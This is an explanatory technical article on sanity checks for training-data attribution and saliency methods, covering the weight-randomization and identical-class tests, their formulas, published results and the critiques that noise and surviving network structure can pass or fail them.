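# Sanity checks for training-data attribution: identical-class and weight-randomization tests

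## What attribution scores are and what a sanity check can show

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's prediction back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method takes a trained model, a test input and the training set, and gives each training example a number, called an attribution score, for its relevance to the prediction. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a method broadly as any function that maps a test example and an ordered training set of n examples to n real numbers. This definition doesn't specify what the scores measure. Some methods estimate how the prediction would change if an example were missing from the training set, while others measure how similarly the network processes a training example and the test input. These two approaches can give the highest score to different training examples.

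Researchers use the scores to explain single predictions, debug models, select training data and trace facts to their sources, according to *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software toolkit for evaluating attribution methods. In all of these uses, a wrong score looks much like a right one. A sanity check is a quick test of a condition that a working method should meet.

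### One classifier and one test image

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, frog and airplane. Suppose a small convolutional network has been trained to classify these photographs using 5,000 of them. It has about 12,000 weights, denoted together by θ. For a photograph x, it computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. Given a new photograph of a cat, it predicts "cat". An attribution method then ranks the 5,000 training photographs by how relevant each one is to this prediction. This example follows one of the set-ups in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), the founding study for sanity checks on training-data attribution.

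Anyone with access to the network can compute the few quantities used in the scores. An example z pairs an input x with a label y, and its *loss* is the penalty that training reduces, here −log p(y | x; θ). The loss is zero when the network gives the labelled class a probability of one, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For the test photograph, Hanawa and colleagues use the network's predicted class as the label, because they aim to explain the prediction whether or not it is correct.

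The *loss gradient* g(z) is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to every weight, so in the example it has 12,000 entries. It points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z fastest, and its length gives the steepness. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with 12,000 × 12,000, or 144 million, entries. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. *Hidden activations* are the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute between the photograph and the class probabilities. The vector h_last holds the activations of the layer just before the output, and h_all joins those of all hidden layers end to end.

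### The scoring formulas

In the table, z is the test example and z′ is a training example. Angle brackets denote the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors), and cos is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

| Method | Score | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Input similarity | −‖x − x′‖², cos(x, x′) or ⟨x, x′⟩ | The raw inputs are alike; the model plays no part |
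| Representation similarity, last layer | The same three measures on h_last | The inputs are alike in the features that directly feed the output |
| Representation similarity, all layers | The same three measures on h_all | The inputs are alike at every stage of processing |
| Gradient dot product | ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩ | A small training step on z′ would lower the loss on z |
| Gradient cosine | cos(g(z), g(z′)) | Both examples push the weights the same way, however hard |
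| Influence function | ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩ | Removing z′ and retraining would raise the loss on z |
| Relative influence function | cos(H^(−1/2)g(z), H^(−1/2)g(z′)) | Influence, after discounting examples that move the whole model a lot |
| Fisher kernel | ⟨g(z), F⁻¹g(z′)⟩ | Influence, with the Fisher information matrix F in place of the Hessian |

Hanawa and colleagues include input similarity only as a naive baseline. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation of the gradient dot product. A gradient descent step on z′ with step size η changes the weights by −η g(z′). For a small step, the loss on z then falls by about η⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩, so this step lowers the loss on z if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found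 a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step.

The influence function estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z′ were removed from the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from weights that minimise the average training loss and increase the share of z′ in that average by a small amount, ε. The minimum then shifts at a rate of −H⁻¹g(z′) per unit of ε. Removing z′ from n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n, which moves the weights by about H⁻¹g(z′)/n and raises the loss on z by about ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩/n. The factor 1/n is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the table, a large positive score means a helpful example; Koh and Liang define influence with the opposite sign. Because of the inverse Hessian, an example has more influence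 if its gradient points in a direction where the other examples hardly constrain the weights. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and weights at its exact minimum, and deep networks usually satisfy neither assumption.

The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, over labels that follow the model's predicted probabilities. Like the Hessian, it has one row and one column per weight, so influence functions and Fisher kernels both take a lot of computation. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p weights, and they offer approximations that avoid forming the matrix. Even with one of these, Hanawa and colleagues found the inversion too slow for a network of 2.2 million weights, and they report no class-test results for influence functions or Fisher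 kernels on it.

The formulas can disagree even in an invented model with only two weights. Suppose the test gradient is (2, 1), training example A has the gradient (1, 0.5), and training example B has (3, −1). The dot product is 2.5 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. The cosine is 1 for A and about 0.71 for B, so A ranks first. If the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.25 along the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first coordinate by 4 and multiplies the second by 4. The influence scores are then 2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, so B, the most helpful example by dot product, is now harmful. This happens because the rest of the training data hold the first weight nearly in place, so B acts mainly through the second weight, where its gradient opposes that of the test example. All three calculations are correct, and the rankings alone don't show which formula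 fits the purpose.

A few other methods are common. The representer point method, introduced by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues in 2018, refits the network's last layer so that its output for a class is a sum with one term per training example. TracIn, from Garima and colleagues, takes gradient dot products at several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), multiplies each by the learning rate at that checkpoint, and adds them up. TRAK, from Park and colleagues, shortens the gradients by random projection, treats the network as a logistic regression on the shortened gradients, and averages influence estimates over several models trained on different random subsets of the data.

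### Checking scores by retraining

The most direct check on a score is to delete the training example, retrain from scratch and see how the prediction changes. For the cat photograph, this takes 5,000 training runs, one for each deleted photograph. Koh and Liang did this for logistic regression on handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, and the estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. For a convolutional network, they instead removed each of 100 images in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), continuing training this way may measure the effect of the additional steps instead of the effect of the missing example, especially if training had not converged.

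For deep networks, one training run per deletion is also not enough. The initial weights and the order of the training batches are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole approach on this fact. Deleting one example out of thousands usually changes the model less than a new random seed does. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this noise often overshadows the influence of a single example. They advise trusting attribution scores only for pairs of training and test examples whose influence is detectable despite the noise, and such pairs were rare in their experiments. Averaging over many seeds helps but requires many more training runs. In an experiment described in *LoRIF* (2026), measuring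 the effect of deleting just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, took 2,550 training runs (51 models for each of 50 seeds).

A common remedy is to delete many examples at once. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed, one retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data and predicts its output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test points.

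Removing groups of examples gives a more stable signal than removing single examples, but it still takes many training runs. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained 12,000 networks, using 40 seeds for each of 300 CIFAR-10 subsets. For the median test image, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. By their formula, that much noise lowers a five-seed score by roughly a quarter, even for a method that predicts perfectly. The noise was much lower for two language models that started from pretrained weights, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.39. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise and correct for it, which cuts the number of retrainings needed to match a five-seed score by a factor of two to five. Even so,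 hundreds of training runs are impractical for a model that takes weeks to train once.

Not everyone accepts deletion as the right standard. Garima and colleagues point out that if a training set contains two near-identical copies of an example, deleting one will probably not change the prediction, even if the two together shaped it.

### Three cheap tests

Hanawa and colleagues sidestep retraining by testing for minimal requirements. Informally, the three tests are as follows.

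- **Weight-randomization test:** the ranking of training examples should change almost completely when random weights replace the trained ones.
- **Identical class test:** the top-scored training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test point.
- **Identical subclass test:** if one merges the classes into larger groups and trains a model on the groups alone, the top-scored example should still come from the test point's original class.

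These tests take much less compute than an LDS evaluation. Weight randomization needs a second set of scores from an untrained network. The identical class test uses the dataset's existing labels, and the identical subclass test needs one model trained with merged labels. Hanawa and colleagues designed the two class tests and adapted weight randomization from earlier work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that led to a prediction.

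Each test checks a necessary condition for soundness, so failing it shows that a method is unsound, but passing it does not show that a method is sound. For example, a method that ignores the network's weights and activations and returns a random training photograph of the predicted class would pass the identical class test on every test image, while giving no information about which photographs of that class mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features such as pixels, notes that those methods can likewise pass randomization checks and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

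Whether a condition is necessary depends on what the scores are for. It is hard to dispute that a method for explaining a trained model should depend on the model's weights. The class conditions have a narrower basis, because Hanawa and colleagues derive them for *similarity-based explanation*, in which a user sees a training example as a precedent. For example, the model takes this image for a cat because similar images in its training data were cats. Citing a dog as the precedent would make the explanation nonsensical. The influence function, however, estimates the effect of removing an example, and its definition does not guarantee that the most helpful example shares the test point's class. In a logistic regression that separates ones from sevens, Koh and Liang found many training images of sevens that were harmful for a test image of a seven. Failing a class test is therefore evidence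 that a method is a poor source of precedents, but weaker evidence that it misjudges the effects of removal.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Hanawa and colleagues sort the tests by two qualities from the literature on explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. Input similarity can be plausible without being faithful. It might select a training photograph of a cat in the same pose, which would satisfy most users even though its formula doesn't use the network. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Training on a blurred truck may have changed the weights in a way that matters for the cat photograph, but few users would accept the truck as a reason.

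In this scheme, the weight-randomization test is a minimal check of faithfulness, and the identical class and identical subclass tests are minimal checks of plausibility. The argument that plausibility matters rests on psychological research into algorithm aversion, people's tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Hanawa and colleagues reason that a user who is shown a training image of a dog as the explanation for a prediction of "cat" will suspect the model is wrong, even when the prediction is right, and will eventually ignore the model.

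*How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, in quanda's toolkit documentation, classifies the tests differently. It lists weight randomization among heuristics, and it lists predicting a model's decision from its attributions, which is close to what the identical class test measures, among practical tasks. This is partly justified, because the identical class test uses the predicted class and not the true one. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a method passes by returning a dog, so the test does partly track the model's behaviour. But the test uses no other fact about the model, and the rule that picks a random photograph of the predicted class also passes, so plausibility still seems the better label for it.

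### The design of the founding study

Hanawa and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They compared 14 scores. Nine apply one of three similarity measures to raw inputs, last-layer activations or all activations, and the other five are the gradient-based scores in the table of formulas. They used two image collections, two text collections and two sets of numerical tables.

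| Dataset | Task | Training examples per run | Models (approximate number of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 5,500 | Logistic regression (8,000); convolutional network (12,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 5,000 | Logistic regression (31,000); convolutional network (12,000); MobileNetV2 (2.2 million) |
| TREC | Questions, 6 classes | 2,726 | Logistic regression (7,000); recurrent network (20,000) |
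| AGNews | News articles, 4 classes | 6,000 | Logistic regression (9,000); recurrent network (27,000) |
| Vehicle | 18 measurements, 4 classes | 423 | Logistic regression (76); three-layer network (1,000) |
| Segment | 19 measurements, 7 classes | 924 | Logistic regression (140); three-layer network (1,000) |

The researchers ran each test ten times. Each time, they trained a model on a random subset of the training data, drew 500 test points at random, and scored every training example in the subset against each test point. For weight randomization, they then computed the rank correlation between the scores from the trained network and those from a randomly initialised one. A correlation near zero is a pass. For the class tests, they computed a success rate, the share of test points whose top-scored example had the required class or subclass. The subclass test used only test points that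 the model classified correctly.

For the CIFAR-10 tests, Hanawa and colleagues first trained the models on all 50,000 training photographs and then trained them further on 5,000 of them, because models trained on the 5,000 alone performed much worse. The scores rank only those 5,000, although all 50,000 shaped the weights. This matters little for a test that checks the class of the top example, but it would matter a good deal if the scores were read as effects of removing examples from training.

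The models are tiny by today's standards. In 12 of the 13 dataset-model pairs, the model has at most about 31,000 parameters. The exception, MobileNetV2, has 2.2 million. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention that researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters, which is more than 20,000 times as many as MobileNetV2 has and about four million times as many as the small convolutional network has.

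## Weight randomization for saliency maps, and how noise passes it

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's prediction, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map. The simplest kind, the gradient map, records how fast the predicted class's score changes as each pixel changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight-randomization test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They objected that researchers often chose between saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. Their cautionary example is an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data. Its output closely resembles the maps from several popular methods, and it can also highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class.

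### Randomizing the network from the output down

To run the test, one computes a method's saliency map for an image from the trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random values, then recomputes the map and measures how similar the two maps are. One then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that hardly changes as they are randomized can't help anyone debug the model. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, with similar results.

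Their largest network was Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), which they randomized in 17 steps. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations between pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of matching patches. The last correlates the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each map.

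| Method | How it computes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations, with weights from their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs) | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |
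| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image to the input, times the change in pixel value | Depends on the measure |

For the last two methods, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The other three measures stayed much higher, and a bird in a photograph was still visible in the maps after several steps. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Multiplying a picture by random numbers pixel by pixel makes the signs random but preserves the outline, especially if the background is zero, as it is for handwritten digits.

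Architecture alone can also produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which neighbouring units are active. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active neighbours and so the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so edges stand out even with a random filter.

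The second test in the paper shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly permuted labels until its predictions matched those labels on more than 95% of the training set. It could only do this by memorising, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. Both networks have trained weights, but only the second has learned a general relationship between images and labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still marked most of a digit's strokes as positive evidence for the class.

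### Why random noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (CVPR 2023, a computer-vision conference), starts from a conflict between the weight-randomization test and an occlusion test, which covers the regions a map scores highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls. According to the appendix to the 2022 preprint, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 top-scored regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0).

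Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although all three beat it under weight randomization. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution, also did better. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, occlusion is an imperfect standard, because partly blurred photographs are unnatural inputs and the results depend on how one covers the regions. The conflict between the two tests therefore doesn't show which is at fault, and Binder and colleagues rely mainly on a mathematical argument.

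Let A be a patch of the map from the trained network and B the same patch after randomization. Their SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ denotes a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first factor is never above 1 in size. If the covariance isn't negative, the second factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it then equals C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With C₂ at a hundredth of the summed variances, that comes to about 0.01. Since a low SSIM counts as a good result, two maps of independent random noise get a nearly perfect score while containing no information about the model.

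Other measures have the same problem. Spearman's correlation is the covariance of the ranks divided by their standard deviations, so it is zero for independent noise, and a method can score lower only if its rankings tend to reverse when the weights change. Binder and colleagues also scaled each map to a mean square of 1 and measured the mean squared difference between maps. For independent noise with a mean of zero this difference is 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to that in their experiments. A map that depended entirely on the trained weights could give the same number, so the measure can't distinguish sensitivity from noise.

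Some of the gradient map's advantage over guided backpropagation may come from its being noisier. Earlier research on "shattered gradients" had found that in deep ReLU networks, the gradient with respect to the input statistically resembles noise.

### Structure that survives randomization

A good method can also do badly because randomizing the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour in place. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't either, whatever g is. A faithful map must then score that pixel near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike. In a VGG-16 network with everything above layer 12 randomized, LRP maps for five random seeds kept much of their structure. The maps for a photograph of a fish still showed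 its outline clearly.

ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed significantly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful method should give this result, because the network's output hadn't changed much.

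Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two groups of units of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues' formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the weaker group contributes more to the unit's output. Regions that strongly activate the last intact layer will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of the random weights above that layer.

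Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They conclude that researchers can use the similarity score to check whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps, but shouldn't use it to rank methods. This seems right. The argument about noise applies at every stage of randomization, although the argument about surviving structure is weaker once every layer is random, because no trained features remain.

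### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) give another reason why a sound method might fail the weight-randomization test. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too. The two saliency maps can then look alike because both are correct.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to run the comparison on several tasks that could have produced the same image, and to average the differences between the trained and random maps, weighted by each task's probability given the image. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map:

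- They deleted the bottom half of half the digit images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
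- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, the maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in some settings. The original result still holds for ordinary digits and photographs, where a user couldn't tell a trained network from a random one by its guided backpropagation map. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from selected examples, the kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. More broadly, Yona and Greenfeld worry that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between existing methods.

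### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair the test. One change was to randomize layers starting from the input, which removes the trained low-level features first, so less structure can survive. With either order, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first randomized layer. But every saliency method did better when randomization started from the input, including guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization in the original order.

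They also propose two new scores. *Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes some of the noise that improves the scores of gradient-based methods. These methods did worse on it than on the original test, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

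*Efficient MPRT* compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the histogram (how evenly the values spread over the bins), and reports the relative rise after full randomization. Random maps have about the same entropy for both networks, so they should score near zero. In the experiments, random maps scored lower than on the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP ranked slightly below them. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing their 2018 order.

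Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of all three tests by checking whether scores stay stable under small disturbances to the input or model and change under large ones. One of the new versions had the highest reliability in each of 16 settings, though often by less than the margin of error. No version scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Every saliency method they tried, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent under randomization, so all of them pass if the test requires only that the weights have some effect.

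### The reply: only a necessary condition

Defenders of the test can answer that it was never meant to rank methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Adebayo and colleagues present their results as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, not as "a verdict on existing methods".

This reply answers the objection about noise, because bad methods can also meet a necessary condition. It is a weaker answer to the other objections. If a faithful map should keep some structure after partial randomization, then a large change is not a necessary condition, and a faithful method can fail the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from Yona and Greenfeld's results that a failure on one combination of method, network and task doesn't show that the method ignores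 weights in general. The reply works best for the strictest version of the test, in which all weights are random and a method fails only if its map stays nearly the same.

Recent papers still run the test from the output down, but they interpret it case by case, apparently without an agreed threshold. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases, runs the test on 40 images. GradCAM's rank correlation with the original maps was 0.39 after randomization of the classifier layer and 0.18 for the fully random network. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, the correlation was 0.75 and 0.81 after the first two steps and 0.26 at the end. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and advises caution about its good scores for locating diseased spots. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) is more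 lenient. Its maps for a steering model kept a correlation of 0.56 after full randomization, which it attributes to the geometry of the input, and it still concludes that the maps depend substantially on the weights.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), on explaining weather and climate models, compares the trained model's maps with those of randomized models. As a useful control, it also compares maps from five differently randomized models with one another. The randomized models' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. If the maps were pure noise, they would be equally unrelated in both comparisons.

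### From pixels to training examples

Training-data attribution scores training examples instead of pixels, and Hanawa and colleagues compare a trained network with a fully random one. The objection about intact lower layers therefore mostly does not apply, but the objection about noise still applies in full.

A "method" could draw a new random score for each of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in the earlier example every time it runs. Its rankings for the trained network and the random one would be independent, so for a single test image their expected Spearman correlation would be zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,999, or about 0.014. The average over 500 test images would almost always be within 0.002 of zero. The method would pass perfectly without using the network, the test image or the training data. If it instead drew its scores once and reused them, the correlation would be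 1 and it would fail, although its scores would be just as meaningless.

The random seed used in training can make an attribution method's rankings noisy, even though real methods don't generate their scores at random. The evidence on shattered gradients doesn't establish this, because it concerns gradients with respect to pixels, and attribution methods mostly use gradients with respect to weights. One way to check for seed noise is to rank the examples with two networks trained on the same data from different seeds. If those two rankings are nearly uncorrelated, a near-zero correlation between a trained network's ranking and a random network's is no evidence that the method's scores depend on what the trained network has learned.

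## Replacing the trained weights: which attribution methods fail

To apply the weight-randomization test to an attribution method, one ranks the whole training set twice for the same test input, once with the trained network and once with random weights in the same architecture. Suppose the trained network predicts class ŷ for the input x. The method gives each of the n training examples z′ᵢ a score R((x, ŷ), z′ᵢ), and sorting the scores gives each example a rank aᵢ. Scoring again with random weights gives it a second rank, bᵢ. Without ties, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is

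ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

### An example with five training photographs

Suppose the training set had only five images, and a method using the trained network ranked them A, B, C, D, E for the cat photograph. The table shows four rankings the method might produce with the random network.

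| Order with random weights | Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 2 | 0.9 |
| A, D, E, C, B | 18 | 0.1 |
| C, D, A, E, B | 22 | −0.1 |

Input similarity always produces the unchanged order because it doesn't use the network. The orders with correlations of 0.1 and −0.1 would both count as passes, but with only five images, they could easily be due to chance, because correlations between unrelated orders of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5.

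The correlation is a poor measure of change at the top of the list. When A and B swap places, ρ is still 0.9, but a user who sees only the top example gets a different explanation. In the order A, D, E, C, B, ρ is only 0.1, but the user gets the same explanation from a network that has learned nothing. With 5,000 training examples, the top ten have almost no effect on ρ.

*GNN-VIEW* avoids Spearman's correlation because most of the scores in its weather models are almost zero, which would inflate the correlation. Instead, it correlates the scores themselves and uses Kendall's measure for the rankings. Gradient dot products can have a similar problem, since training examples that a network fits well have small gradients and so get scores near zero.

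### The results

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on all 13 of their dataset-model pairs. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so only the seven neural networks have results for representation similarity. The table shows the average correlations for these seven. Its last row, from the identical-class test, gives the share of test inputs whose nearest training input, by raw distance, has the predicted class.

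| Method | MNIST | Segment | TREC | Vehicle | AGNews | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input similarity, all three measures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
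| All layers, distance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| All layers, cosine | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| All layers, dot product | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Five gradient-based methods, largest absolute value | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| *Nearest raw input has the predicted class* | 93% | 93% | 70% | 65% | 39% | 26% | 26% |

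The gradient-based methods pass easily. The averages for the influence function, relative influence function, Fisher kernel, gradient dot product and gradient cosine are all within 0.08 of zero on all 13 models, including logistic regression. (The paper reports values for influence functions and Fisher kernels on MobileNetV2, although according to its appendix the researchers did not examine them on that model.) The influence function and the Fisher kernel pass even though their top-ranked example often has the wrong class. Random scores would pass too, so these results rule out only one kind of failure.

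Hanawa and colleagues also tried versions of the gradient methods that replace the dot product between gradients with their negative squared distance. The correlations were somewhat larger in absolute value, up to 0.18, and mostly negative. A negative correlation means that the random network tends to reverse the trained network's order, so the two rankings are still slightly related. Such small differences are a poor basis for preferring one method to another, and Binder and colleagues reject using randomization tests to rank saliency methods.

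### No agreed pass mark

The paper marks correlations between −0.088 and 0.088 as consistent with no relationship. This is the 95% interval for two unrelated rankings of 500 items, which suggests that Hanawa and colleagues used the number of test inputs. But each ranking contains between 423 and 6,000 training examples, so the interval should range from ±0.095 for the smallest to ±0.025 for the largest. On MNIST, with 5,500 training examples, it would be ±0.026, and the gradient dot product's correlation of −0.08 would fall outside it. This hardly matters in practice, because a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

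The verdicts on representation similarity depend more on the threshold. Hanawa and colleagues count the three all-layer measures and the last-layer dot product as failing because their correlations exceed 0.7 on MNIST or Vehicle. They count last-layer distance and cosine as passing, and describe the correlations as low for all datasets and models. But on Segment these two measures have correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 on MNIST and TREC.

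The paper sets no numerical threshold for passing. If each method is judged by its worst result, any threshold between 0.62 and 0.78 reproduces the published verdicts. All six representation measures would fail if the threshold were 0.5, or if every correlation had to lie within the paper's own interval of ±0.088. The gradient methods pass under all of these rules.

An earlier version of the study, *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation* (2020), did require a success rate of at least 0.5 on every dataset, which it called a loose condition. It used an *identical instance test* instead of weight randomization, checking whether a correctly classified training example is its own top-ranked example. Raw-input distance and cosine pass that test whatever the network has learned, since every photograph is its own nearest neighbour. Both fail the weight-randomization test by construction,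 so it catches methods that the identical instance test misses.

### Why a random network can agree with a trained one

Representation similarity has a correlation of 0.79 even though it uses the weights. The paper doesn't explain why, but it is partly because random layers tend to preserve similarities between inputs.

In a layer with m units whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/m, each unit outputs the dot product of the input and its own weight vector. For two inputs x and x′, the product of a unit's two outputs averages ⟨x, x′⟩/m, so the sum over all m units averages ⟨x, x′⟩. The typical error is about 1/√m of the product of the two inputs' lengths, or 25% with 16 units and 3% with 1,000. A ReLU changes the similarity values but, in a wide layer, not their order, because the cosine between the activations of two inputs at angle θ is about (sin θ +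 (π − θ) cos θ)/π, which falls steadily as θ grows. A wide random network therefore ranks the training examples much as raw input similarity does.

The trained network will give a similar ranking if training has also left the input similarities mostly intact. That seems more likely on datasets where similar inputs already tend to share a class. The last row of the table shows the share that do. On MNIST and Segment, where the share is 93%, the correlation for all-layer distance is nearly 0.8. It falls as the share falls, to 0.02 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. The match is close, but all-layer cosine doesn't follow the pattern on Vehicle, and seven networks with four kinds of architecture can't establish the explanation.

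The same reasoning helps explain why the last layer usually has lower correlations. In the small convolutional network, this layer has only 16 numbers, each an average over the whole image. With random weights, these averages lose much of the information about which photographs resemble each other. The full set of activations also includes the early layers, which stay closer to the pixels. If the convolutions preserve the image size, the first two of the six convolutional layers contain about three-quarters of all activations. The last layer's low correlation may therefore come partly from the random network preserving similarity poorly, and not only from what the trained network has learned.

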